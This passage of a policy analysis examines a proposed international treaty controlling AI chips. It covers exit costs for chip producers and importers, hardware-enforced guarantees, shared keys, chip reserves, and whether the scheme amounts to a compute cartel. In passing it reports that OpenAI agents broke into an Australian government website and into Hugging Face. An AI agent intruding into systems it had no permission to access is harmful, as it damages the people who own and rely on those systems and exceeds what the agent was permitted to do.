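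Monitoring the factories would mainly stop a producer from secretly building up a stock of ungoverned chips before leaving. The full producer in the worked example has 10 million governed chips that others can disable. If its first ungoverned chips appear six months after it leaves and it has no secret stock, it has no working chips during those six months, so its bindingness is 100%. With 5 million hidden chips, its bindingness over the same period is 75%. After four years the figures are 30% without a secret stock and 27% with one, so by then monitoring makes very little difference.

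Under the article, sales of chips between parties would carry a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment would not. Before an equipment sale, the ISIA would assess the risk that the receiving party would divert the machines or withdraw from the treaty. A factory can make chips for many years, and the drafters explain in their notes on If Anyone Builds It that they worry about a state that joins, builds an industry and leaves.

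The equipment rule keeps *R*, an importer's supply of chips after leaving the treaty, close to zero. An importer with enough machines to make half its own chips would in the long run be bound by only 50% instead of 100%. Article VI therefore binds producers by inspecting their factories and importers by keeping them dependent on imported chips, an arrangement critics would call a cartel.

As written, the equipment rule binds producers too, because it covers transfers within a party as well as between parties. A new Dutch lithography machine for TSMC's plants in Arizona would need the ISIA's approval, and an honest assessment would have to consider how likely the United States was to withdraw. A strict agency could stop the United States from completing a domestic supply chain and so keep it dependent on Taiwan and South Korea. But an approval rule does not affect machines already installed,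 and if the council had only the United States and China as members, each would help to judge its own requests.

Article VIII could also hold producers back, because it lists better AI chips and better methods of making them among the kinds of research that the ISIA would supervise or ban. A ban would stop Nvidia from extending its lead, but it would also stop Huawei, or an Indian designer, from catching up by legal means.

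If monitoring proves infeasible, the drafters suggest banning the production of new AI chips altogether. A ban would weaken the treaty's hold on producers. A full producer with 10 million governed chips would still have 10 million after two years inside the treaty. If it left, its factories could make up to 20 million in that time, even if all its governed chips stopped working. Any cap on output has a similar effect, because a state that leaves escapes the cap.

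Dismantling the factories would bind producers for much longer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and accept that a state could break out of the agreement much faster as a result.

### Dismantling on departure

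The annotated draft requires dismantling only of states that leave. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, four times the NPT's notice period. During that year the departing state must help the ISIA remove or disable all its large chip clusters, along with assets such as advanced chipmaking equipment. If every state complied, both an importer and a full producer would leave with almost no AI compute and no way to make more, so their bindingness would be close to 100%. The producer would lose far more in absolute terms. Taiwan, for example, would have to give up factories that also make processors for much of the world's phones.

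In practice this depends on the cooperation of a government that has just decided to leave the treaty. If it refuses, other parties can use Article XII, which allows "Protective Actions" against anyone who appears to be developing superintelligence, including states that have withdrawn. These actions range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware.

Military enforcement would bring back an asymmetry, this time based on armed strength. Other members might bomb a data centre in the Gulf, as Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2025, but they are very unlikely to bomb chip factories in the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan have valuable factories to lose and no nuclear weapons of their own to deter an attack, but they have American military support, which might matter more than anything in the treaty.

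### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Aarne and Petrie propose building more of the commitment into the chips through flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), which could support two kinds of comprehensive agreement.

In a verification-based agreement, the chips prove facts about their use but don't restrict it. Ideally every state able to make AI chips would join. Each would comply because it expected that if it stopped, the others would stop too and perhaps retaliate in other ways. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce the limits, for example by blocking the training of a model above a certain size until it has passed safety tests. A government can't cancel the rules on its own chips just by announcing that it has left the agreement.

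Under a ruleset, a departing producer's existing chips therefore stay restricted until it can replace them, which would not happen under verification. Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think verification would usually be more stable, because of what happens between two rival blocs after one defects. By their test, a bloc stays if *w* × (1 − *p*) × *q* is less than 1, where *w* is the value of winning the race, *p* is the risk of catastrophe and *q* is the defector's chance of winning.

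Suppose *w* is 1.5 and *p* is 0.1. Under verification, the rival notices the defection quickly and starts racing too, so *q* stays near one-half and defecting is worth about 0.68, less than the 1 a bloc gets by staying. Under a ruleset, one bloc might secretly find a way to unlock its chips while its rival's are still locked. If that raised *q* to 80%, defecting would be worth 1.08, and the agreement would no longer be stable.

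By the same test, a race is never worthwhile, however good the odds of winning, if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*w*, which is one-third when *w* is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie's text gives the threshold as 1/*w*, apparently by mistake.) With an 80% chance of winning and *w* at 1.5, the leading bloc would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, unless the lagging bloc offered concessions.

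The result depends heavily on how much the leaders fear a catastrophe and on the model's simplifying assumption that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, which makes defecting more tempting than it is in the model. Verification is also weak against a sudden collapse of the agreement, because members keep large numbers of unrestricted chips that they could turn to forbidden uses on the day it failed.

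The model also has no importers, and its two blocs stay in the agreement because of the danger of a race rather than the loss of compute.

#### Balance of power and sovereignty

Even a safe AI race could frighten the states losing it, so Aarne and Petrie consider two kinds of reassurance. A balance-of-power guarantee would prevent any major state from getting too far ahead. It might cap compute, require leaders to share their best models, or let each bloc disable much of the others' compute. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader advance but limit how it used its lead. The leader might promise not to undermine other states' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. The weapons promise would also protect states without nuclear arms, which include most importers.

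Leading states would much prefer to offer a sovereignty guarantee, but lagging states have reason to demand a balance of power early, while they still have military and economic leverage. Only the power to disable one another's chips would directly increase how much compute a producer would lose by leaving the treaty. A cap on compute would reduce that loss, for the same reason a cap on chip production would. Sovereignty guarantees don't change the amount of compute, and Aarne and Petrie consider some ways of verifying them among their most speculative ideas.

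### A common standard and subsidised pilots

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, approaches the problem from the importers' side in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. He writes mainly about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He argues that restricting these models without offering a supervised alternative pushes users towards less visible providers and deepens poorer countries' dependence. His alternative is governed chips, which would record large training runs while the models circulated freely.

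Gomes proposes an open standard for remote attestation. Any company could build hardware to this standard and patent its own design for a limited time, but no company or country would control the checking. Regional bodies under organisations such as the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur would verify the results and handle disputes. Development banks and other donors would pay for the first governed chips in public services such as health, farming advice and schools. A chip that missed a compliance check would lose some of its capabilities but not shut down at once.

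These measures could considerably reduce an importer's fear of an unjust cut-off, but they don't make it easier to leave the treaty. Subsidised chips give the importer more compute than it would otherwise have, so it would lose more if the donors stopped replacing them. A regional body that only checks chips also has less power than whoever signs their firmware. Gomes recognises the danger that poorer countries could end up using a verification system they do not govern.

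He argues that leading states would accept governed chips out of self-interest. He expects a patchwork of rules without a common system, and points out that 42 American states introduced AI bills in 2025. Chip companies would rather build to one standard than to several, much as nearly 200 countries adopted common standards for aviation. Governments that already restrict exports would get a more precise tool than an embargo, and their companies could sell in more markets.

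This explains well why Nvidia might put controls in the chips it exports, but it is a much less convincing reason for the United States to accept them in its own data centres. Gomes's examples of conditional access (the AI Diffusion Rule, an older programme for approved foreign buyers, and a revenue-sharing deal on sales to China) all set terms for foreign customers. The American state bills mostly concern how companies develop and use AI, so a hardware standard would do little to harmonise them. A government that wanted to supervise other countries' chips could adopt his standard for exports and exempt its own chips, as the Chip Security Act would do.

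### How the remedies change the cost of leaving

The table rates these remedies, and two others often suggested for importers, by how they would affect importers and producers. It lists an importer's risk of an unjust cut-off separately from its exit cost because a measure can reduce one without changing the other.

| Remedy | Producer's exit cost | Importer's exit cost | Importer's risk of an unjust cut-off | Experience so far |
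|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of chip factories | Higher for the first months | No change | No change | Inspectors monitor nuclear plants; untested for chips |
| Approval for chipmaking machines | Higher for years, if it applies to producers too | Stays high | No change | Export controls only |
| Keys shared among several states | Higher at first, if the producer needs others' signatures | No change, or lower if one ally can sign | Lower | Untested |
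| Reserve of chips for importers | No change | No change, if only compliant states can use it | Lower | A nuclear fuel bank that no state has yet used |
| Producer's own chips held abroad | Slightly higher | No change | Slightly lower | Untested as a treaty measure |
| Guaranteed supply | Almost no change | No change if conditional; lower if not | Lower, if suppliers keep their word | Nuclear fuel contracts, with a mixed record |
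| Short-lived licences | Higher only with shared keys | Higher | Higher, unless others can renew them | Untested |
| Rules that lapse unless renewed | Lower once they lapse | Lower once they lapse | Lower | Common in domestic law |

#### Keys shared among several states

Whether shared keys bind a producer depends on how many signatures a chip needs. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, all the approvers (major states or blocs) have to sign any change to the rules, but fewer of them, perhaps only one, can extend the existing firmware.

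If one signature is enough for an extension, importers are well protected, but a producer that is an approver could leave the treaty and keep renewing its own chips. *m* would be 0 for that producer but still close to 1 for an importer that every approver refused to help. If an extension needed a majority, a departing producer would need support from others, but a majority could also refuse extensions to any state to force concessions. With three approvers, two could do this to the third. Shared keys therefore bind producers only if the approvers collectively have a power that each has good reason to fear.

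Importers could also have a say in the arrangement. Aarne and Petrie propose that smaller states might act together as one approver, which would let them block new rules. Under a majority rule, they would also have a vote on whether a departing producer's chips kept working. This would not help a single importer in a dispute with its own bloc.

Even the strictest version affects only chips already installed. In the worked example, the full producer loses a third of its compute under shared keys after two years, and a smaller share each year after that. Controls on production could last longer. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking the machines in factories that make the flexHEG's own security processor, so that producing a different design requires the international body's authorisation. Extending such locks to the machines that make AI chips might delay a departing producer considerably, but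 nobody has shown that its engineers couldn't bypass them.

They also mention, in a footnote, that states could deliberately distribute the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make chips alone. A producer could then lose more by leaving the treaty for as long as the division lasted, and no special circuits would be needed. This runs against current policy in Washington and Beijing, which are spending heavily to make their supply chains less dependent on others. Article VI's approval rule could provide a legal way to keep the chain divided, if the ISIA applied it as strictly to the strongest producers as to importers.

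#### Reserves and guaranteed supply

A reserve could protect an importer from an unjust cut-off, much as the nuclear fuel bank is meant to. With licensed chips and no reserve, the importer deciding whether to join would do so only if it put the risk of an unjust cut-off below one-third. If a neutral state held 250,000 chips for it, outside the key-holder's control, that limit would rise to 40%. With 500,000 chips, it would rise to one-half, the same as if the importer's own chips had no disabling function. The treaty would still bind the importer by 100%, because it could not draw on the reserve after breaking the rules.

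Like the fuel bank, this reserve needs a trusted body to judge compliance. It is also expensive. At the 2025 price of an H100, 500,000 chips would cost about $16 billion. If they lasted four years, replacing them would cost about $4 billion a year for this importer alone, whereas uranium can be stored for much longer. The state that holds the reserve could recover some of the cost by renting out computing time until the chips are needed.

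A reserve could also bind a producer if the producer kept some of its own chips on other members' territory and would forfeit them by leaving. If the full producer held 3 million of its 10 million installed chips abroad, its bindingness would be 10% after two years and 6% after four. American companies already run data centres in the Gulf, and a host government could threaten to seize them. The loss would be small for a state that can make 10 million chips a year, but it would matter more to a producer whose foreign suppliers also refused to serve it.

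A supply guarantee is cheaper but relies on a promise. Article VI's presumption of approval comes close to such a guarantee, but it removes only the ISIA's objection to a sale. It does not oblige Nvidia to sell or the American government to grant an export licence. A stronger treaty would require producers to supply every compliant party, and would let an importer go to another producer if one refused. India's 30-year fuel contract for Tarapur shows how weak one supplier's promise can be, and France's replacement deliveries show the value of having a second supplier.

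If the guarantee covers only compliant members, the importer loses as much by leaving as it would without the guarantee. An unconditional guarantee would raise *R* and make leaving easier. Either way, the producer could leave without losing any of its own compute, unless the treaty also made it forfeit something, such as chips held abroad.

#### Expiry dates

If states can't agree on a renewal, chips lock when a short-lived permission expires, whereas a rule that lapses stops restricting them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest flexHEG firmware might expire after only a month, so that engineers could fix faults quickly. If states then can't agree on the next version, the lockdown puts the most pressure on the state least able to wait. That will usually be an importer, since a producer can start making other chips.

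Gomes would require states to reauthorise the rules periodically. If they fail to agree, the rules lapse and the chips become less restricted. This protects an importer from obligations that outlive their purpose. It also gives the importer a regular chance to bargain, which the NPT's members gave up when they extended the treaty indefinitely. The annotated draft has no end date and provides for a review conference every three years.

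A date on which the rules might lapse would also help a producer that wanted to leave. It could wait for that date and lose nothing, or start making ungoverned chips about six months earlier so that they were ready in time. Article VI's inspectors would probably notice the early production, but the other parties would then have to decide whether it breached rules that were about to end.

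## The objection that such a treaty would be a compute cartel

A treaty that limits AI chips, or the machines that make them, has to settle who may have them. Critics call it a compute cartel if chip-rich states use it to limit everyone else's access. The charge is more serious when producers can leave the treaty more easily than importers, because limits that both accepted may bind only the importers once a producer leaves.

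### What governments have said

Importing governments have said much about who controls AI, but neither India nor any Gulf, South-East Asian or African government appears to have taken a public position on a treaty enforced through chips. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

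Pakistan has come closest to making the cartel charge. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that month that Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). He said a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion if a few states set the pace while restrictions held others back (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). In November, Pakistan's UN ambassador added that all states keep the right to use technology peacefully (Turkish news report, *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*). His wording is close to Article IV of the NPT, a treaty Pakistan has never joined.

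India has put more weight on national choice. A senior Indian diplomat asked that everyone have access to AI's benefits (George 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*). Jahangir and Hendrix report that a year later the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, went further and claimed that each nation has a right to shape its AI ecosystem "with the development of its own models". A limit on training would restrict that right even if it applied equally to every state.

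The Gulf governments have made similar points more mildly. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group at the UN, asked for technology transfers and for respect for each state's right to write its own AI policy, according to El Balad's *المجموعة العربية تؤكد بالأمم المتحدة أهمية التعاون الدولي لضمان الاستخدام المسؤول*. Speaking for itself in November 2026, it concentrated on human oversight and on disclosing the risks of AI systems, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia calls for continued human oversight over AI advances at UN*. The Gulf states negotiated for chips directly with Washington, so they may see little to gain from complaining in public. The South-East Asian governments answered the American rule of November 2026 mostly with assurances about compliance.

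African governments have been blunter. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo said developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. Jahangir and Hendrix quote South Africa's foreign minister asking for an African stake in the rules, and Nigeria's vice-president refusing to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". South Africa might accept treaty limits that it had helped to write, while Nigeria objects to putting the risks first at all.

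Most of these countries belong to the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, which also includes India, the Gulf states and the ASEAN members. In the G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), its ministers and China's complained that the world's trading, financial and technological systems still contain inequitable structures. The same day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres thanked the group for supporting a global fund to develop AI capacity, according to WAM's *UN Secretary-General urges G77, China to advance financial, climate, technological justice* (2026).

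China presents itself as an ally of the importers. It has founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, with Pakistan among the first members. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, accused certain powers of using monopoly to keep their technological edge and said AI should not become a game for rich countries, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. At the same meeting, the United States rejected any international scheme to control superintelligence. So for now, importers face American export controls without any American promise of restraint in return.

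### What analysts have said

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes three strategies that divided American policy experts. One, the "strategy of control", would keep the most advanced AI technology within a small club of allies, probably including Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE. Its supporters argue partly on safety grounds that the United States and China already have reason to cut corners as they race, and that each additional competitor would leave less room for careful testing. Opponents reply that India and the UAE might quickly stop cooperating on AI safety if they lost access to chips.

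That debate was about American policy, but the club would have much the same members if a treaty created it. A country's exclusion would depend more on trust in its government than on anything that government had done.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) advises middle powers to be careful about relying for their security on AI systems they don't control, and recommends that like-minded states spread their digital infrastructure among themselves. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that enforcement functions in American chips could lead buyers in Asia and the Middle East to prefer suppliers they see as more neutral. Civil society groups at a UN meeting in July 2026 wanted developing countries to lead instead, according to the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice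 Forum* (2026).

### The case for calling it a cartel

If the United States and China agreed on a treaty and then invited all other countries to join, their companies would keep the AI chips they own, which are already most of the world's supply. The two governments would write the rules, and importers that want compute would have to buy or rent it from companies under those governments' authority. The treaty would also restrict sales of chipmaking machines, which would stop importers from building their own chip industries. If an importer complained, it would be told that the limits are necessary for safety, and only states with leading AI laboratories could easily judge whether that is true.

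The cartel objection doesn't require anyone to be lying about safety. The American economist Bruce Yandle observed that laws closing liquor shops on Sundays were supported both by Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and by bootleggers, who sold illegal alcohol while the shops were shut. Sincere concern about AI could likewise give political cover to companies that would profit from having fewer competitors. But a company's interest in a limit is not evidence that the danger is imaginary, just as the bootleggers' interest in Sunday closing didn't show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol.

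Dar made a version of this argument when he said that because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, a handful of companies or capitals could not decide how to manage them. He was asking for a share in the decision, a more modest demand than an end to all limits. Most official complaints are of this kind.

### Testing the charge

In economics, a cartel is a group of sellers who agree to stop competing with one another. They typically limit output, keep new sellers out, punish members who break the agreement, and share the extra profit. For example, in 2005 Samsung and Hynix, which now lead the market for high-bandwidth memory, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing the price of ordinary computer memory and agreed to fines of $300 million and $185 million, respectively.

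How closely a chip treaty resembles a compute cartel depends on what it limits. It could restrict only exports, with members agreeing to keep chips and chipmaking machines from outsiders while building whatever they liked at home. Or it could cap frontier training for every member, as the two drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the website If Anyone Builds It propose.

| Feature of a cartel | Treaty that only polices exports | Treaty that caps everyone's frontier training |
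|---|---|---|
| Members limit output together | They limit what others receive, but not their own projects | Yes, members give up their own largest training runs |
| Barriers to entry | Yes, through limits on chips and machines | Yes, through limits on machines and on training new rivals to existing models |
| Punishment of defectors | Mostly falls on importers | Falls on importers, and on producers only if others control their keys or factories |
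| Gains for members | They keep the lead in AI and can sell access to it | More safety for everyone, and possibly profits from existing models |

Unlike an ordinary cartel, the treaty that only polices exports makes chip companies sell less, and Nvidia has objected strongly to American controls for that reason. The likely winners are companies that own chips and sell AI services, because a Malaysian firm that can't buy chips has to rent computing time or pay for access to a finished model. If there is a cartel, its product is advanced AI, and chips are the input its members deny to competitors.

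Punishment is a poor way to tell a cartel from a legitimate treaty, because both need to deter members from cheating. When other oil producers kept exceeding their agreed output, Saudi Arabia raised its own in 1985 and 1986, and the price collapsed. A treaty would be better if it could impose a comparable penalty on a producer that left. If it can punish only importers, who are the customers in this market, it does not deter its strongest members from exceeding the limits.

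#### Who gains from a limit

The fourth feature best distinguishes a safety treaty from a cartel. A cartel exists to enrich its members at others' expense, whereas a safety treaty should leave most non-members better off too. The kind of limit matters a great deal.

Suppose chip makers sell 10 million chips a year at $30,000 each, and each chip costs $10,000 to make. Their profit is $200 billion. If a treaty caps production at 8 million chips and buyers bid the price up to $40,000, profit rises to $240 billion, while buyers pay more per chip and get fewer chips. Companies that already own chips also gain, because those chips are now worth more.

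A cap on training would have the opposite effect on chip makers. If laboratories stopped their largest projects, demand might fall to 8 million chips and the price to $25,000, leaving a profit of $120 billion. On these numbers, chip makers would have a selfish reason to support a limit on production but oppose one on training. The annotated draft would ban new AI chips if monitoring failed. Makers with no chips left to sell would gain nothing from the ban, but companies that owned old chips could gain a lot.

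A government can take such profits away. In 1990 the United States began taxing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, partly because limits on production had given their manufacturers a windfall. A treaty could direct the extra revenue from scarce chips to a fund for importers. Either draft could do this without changing its training limits.

### Whether the nuclear comparison supports the charge

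Critics on online forums have argued that the NPT is a bad model for controlling chips. They say the treaty was easy to establish because it imposed no controls on the five states that already had nuclear weapons. Those states had an immediate interest in stopping others from getting them and the military power to do so. Some allies that might otherwise have built bombs had access to American ones through NATO. But halting progress in chips would hurt every country that signed, including those that only wanted to buy better computers.

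The claim about the five nuclear-weapon states is slightly too strong. They have some duties under the NPT, but none limits their arsenals, which is what matters for the comparison.

A treaty that only polices exports would be uncomfortably similar to the nuclear case. Producers would limit others and keep their own freedom, roughly as the superpowers did in the collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe. Close allies could use American chips with few restrictions, much as NATO shares nuclear bombs. The history of the NPT suggests that such a treaty is possible, and that India would object, as it did in 1968, to dividing states into two classes.

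The survival of the NPT is no evidence that the strongest states would accept a treaty that caps everyone's training, because they would have to stop doing something they do now. Defenders of chip controls point out that nuclear weapons did not spread to dozens of countries, although many people expected them to. They also argue that a competitive chip industry is in one respect harder to build than a bomb, because the newcomer has to catch up with competitors who keep improving. This is a good argument that producers could keep importers from making their own chips, but it gives no reason to think the producers would restrain themselves.

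The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better precedent for a treaty that binds producers. It limited the production and use of CFCs and required industrial countries to cut first. Developing countries that used little could delay their cuts by ten years. The protocol also restricted trade with states that stayed out. China and India refused to join until the parties agreed in 1990 on a fund to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

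Like a cartel, the ozone treaty limits output and imposes sanctions on outsiders, but few people would call it one, since the rich countries' own industries bore the first cuts. Its success may be hard to repeat for AI. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, while a laboratory that gives up frontier training has no equivalent product. China and India could also make CFCs themselves, so the treaty would have failed without them. An importer that can't make AI chips has much less leverage when asking for a fund.

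### Replies to the charge

#### Incumbents would give up the most

Defenders of a training cap can point out that the leading states would give up the most in absolute terms. The drafts' limit of 10²⁴ operations is less than a hundredth of what the largest known runs have used. American and Chinese laboratories would have to stop work they spend billions of dollars on. Most importers have never trained a model of that size and have no plans to.

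But the cap would also take away abilities importers already have. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If it reached 40% of that in practice, 1,000 H100s would reach the limit in about 29 days. A tenth of India's state-backed pool of 38,000 chips could do it in about eight days, if those chips matched the H100. Jaishankar claimed a right for India to develop its own models, and India would lose that right at the scale where those models might become competitive.

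The leading laboratories would also keep their old models. Scher and colleagues want to preserve the benefits of existing AI, so presumably an American company could go on selling a model trained with 10²⁶ operations before the treaty. An Indian company that trained a rival with a tenth as much compute would break the rules. Economists call this grandfathering. Like the NPT's cutoff date of 1 January 1967, it gives those who were early a lasting legal advantage. Supervised research into better algorithms would not help the newcomer much, because the annotated draft restricts that research too.

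The treaty could weaken this advantage by requiring owners of older models to license them to every party on the same terms, or to share them outright. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring leaders to share their best models as one way to maintain a balance of power. Sharing would help importers, but it would also give more people access to any dangerous abilities the models had.

The absolute burden on producers is a fair reply only while they bear it. A producer that holds its own keys can comply for two years, decide that the limits no longer suit it, and restart its largest projects on the same chips. An importer with licensed chips can't do that. If producers remain free to leave, the cap burdens them most at the beginning and importers most at the end, and the reply fails.

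#### Importers share the danger

Importers would suffer from a catastrophe just as much as producers, and some have already had small losses. Australia's prime minister said in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The same day, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described AI to the Security Council as a threat that none of its members "can contain alone".

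Some states without chip industries want limits on frontier AI. Finland and Norway launched a call that month for testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and a possible international institution. Jahangir and Hendrix, citing the Norwegian government, report that 22 leaders supported it at the start. This counts against the idea that only incumbents want controls. But Finland and Norway were among the 18 allies that faced few limits under the AI Diffusion Rule, so they had less reason than India or Malaysia to worry about their chip supply.

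An importer's gain in safety depends on whose projects the treaty stops. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, and producers' projects account for nine-tenths of it. Over 20 years the total risk is about 18%. A treaty that only kept chips from importers, even if it worked perfectly, would reduce this to about 16.5%. One that stopped the producers' dangerous projects and left everyone else alone would reduce it to about 2%. Under the first treaty, importers would accept nearly all the restrictions for a small part of the possible reduction in risk.

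These figures leave out changes over time. If the producers stopped and importers kept acquiring chips, some importers would eventually reach the frontier themselves, so a lasting treaty would have to include them. Supporters of the strategy of control add that a race between two is safer than a race between five. That gives importers some reason to accept limits even when producers face none, although they would have to trust the two leaders to race carefully.

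Restrictions can also make an importer less safe. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff relied on a Chinese model to defend the system. According to The Indian Express, the company's co-founder told the Security Council that the Chinese model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. A country that had promised to use only one bloc's chips and models might lack such an alternative.

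The shared danger is a strong argument for a treaty that restrains the largest projects, but a weak one if the states running those projects can leave whenever they like. Importers would then still be bound by the rules and face most of the original risk.

#### The alternative is unilateral control

Importers already live with controls that they had no part in writing and that Washington can change at will. One argument is therefore that even an unequal treaty is better than none, because it might give importers notice of changes, a procedure for complaints and some protection from sudden political decisions.

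A treaty with governed chips can do more damage than an American embargo when it goes wrong. Under an embargo, the importer from the worked example would keep its 500,000 ordinary chips. If it also got 250,000 of Huawei's weaker chips a year, it would have the equivalent of about 550,000 good chips after two years, out of an expected 1.5 million. If the chips were licensed and China had joined the treaty, an unjust cut-off would leave it with no usable chips.

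The treaty therefore benefits the importer only if it makes a cut-off much less likely. On these numbers, the risk would have to fall by more than about 37%, for example from 30% to below 19%. This assumes that the importer receives the same chips with or without the treaty as long as nobody cuts it off. An importer that gets better terms inside the treaty could accept a somewhat higher risk.

A treaty could achieve this if a body independent of the producers had to approve any cut-off. If each producer could still refuse export licences on its own, importers would face both the treaty's controls and unilateral ones. Nothing in the American position at the UN suggests that Washington would give up its own export controls in return for a treaty. The United States rejected international controls while its Commerce Department was preparing to tighten restrictions on other countries. The reply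 works only for importers that expect even worse treatment outside the treaty.

#### Supply guarantees and votes

A promise to supply every state that keeps the rules, together with a vote on those rules, would meet much of what governments have asked for. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in September 2026 that states should govern AI by rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape", according to Jahangir and Hendrix. Bangladesh asked for affordable access and technology transfer. The president of South Korea, whose companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, proposed a Global AI Hub that would leave no country without AI's basic benefits.

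The ten elected members of the annotated draft's council may have less power than their numbers suggest. They could outvote the five permanent members if a simple majority of eight decided. But South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands might hold three of the elected seats, and the other seven members would then need a vote from Britain, France or Russia. All three import most of their AI chips, but Britain and France are American allies.

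Even a majority vote could not make a producer deliver chips or renew a licence if the producer had kept the keys. A supply guarantee is weak if breaking it carries no penalty, so importers would need some security, such as keys that no producer controlled alone, a reserve in a neutral country, or the producer's own chips on other members' territory. Without any of these, supply guarantees and votes would make the treaty fairer on paper but do little to answer the charge that it would be a cartel.

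Guaranteed deliveries of foreign chips also can't satisfy a state that wants independence more than access. They would leave India with as many chips as before and no more control over them. To meet Jaishankar's demand in full, the treaty would have to let India build its own supply chain, which would make it easier for India to leave. The drafters therefore can't remove this barrier to entry without weakening the treaty's hold on importers.

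### What excluded states could do

A state could refuse to join, but a small importer that did so alone would lose access to most chips and have very little effect on the treaty. A large group might do better, as China and India did over CFCs, if the producers needed its cooperation. The Gulf states have money and energy for data centres, and India has a large market. The DR Congo and South Africa both connected AI with their critical minerals at the General Assembly. The DR Congo mines about 70% of the world's cobalt, and in 2025 it halted exports and then set quotas, so it has experience restricting supply. But chips contain very little cobalt, and a country that held back minerals would hurt battery makers long before it hurt TSMC.

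States that stayed out could still damage the treaty in another way, by offering their territory to companies that wanted to avoid the rules, since inspectors would have no right to enter data centres there. Doing so would require chips, so the treaty's control over supply becomes more important the fewer states join.

Importers could instead pool their money and build chips together. CSIS says companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit if buyers lost trust in American chips. It points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying American F-35 fighters partly because they worried about control through software. It also cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with keys for the government, which led European and Asian firms to sell alternatives.

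Those buyers had other suppliers. European companies already made fighter jets, and any competent firm could write encryption software. But a French or Israeli designer of AI chips would still need a factory, and the best factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. A joint project by the Gulf states, India and Malaysia would have the same problem, and new fabs with ASML's machines would need export approval, which a treaty would make harder to get. Pooling would be more realistic for a shared stock of chips, or for joint purchases that get small states a better price. The fund for AI capacity that the G77 supports could pay for either.

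Buying from a rival supplier is the most practical choice for a state that can't wait. Winter-Levy describes how Saudi Arabia, when it faced American limits on advanced chips, formed more joint ventures with the Chinese companies Alibaba and SenseTime and invested $400 million in Zhipu AI, a Chinese start-up. He adds that running trained models may need fewer leading chips than training them does, so China could compete there first. Saudi Arabia later obtained American chips as well, and its ties to China may have helped it bargain.

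Cartels attract this kind of competition because they raise prices. In the illustration, a chip maker inside the treaty earns $20,000 per chip before the production cap. After the cap, a chip maker outside the treaty with the same costs would earn $30,000 per chip and could sell as many as it could make. Huawei's costs are probably higher and its chips are worse, but scarcity would make even poor chips more valuable. The more effectively the treaty limited importers, the more China would gain from staying out.

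China's position at the UN therefore fits its commercial interests as the most likely outside supplier. That position would be hard to maintain if China joined the United States in a treaty, because China would then help enforce the limits that Fu condemned. Importers would also lose their only substantial alternative supplier. A treaty without China would preserve that alternative but leave one of the two largest AI programmes unrestrained.
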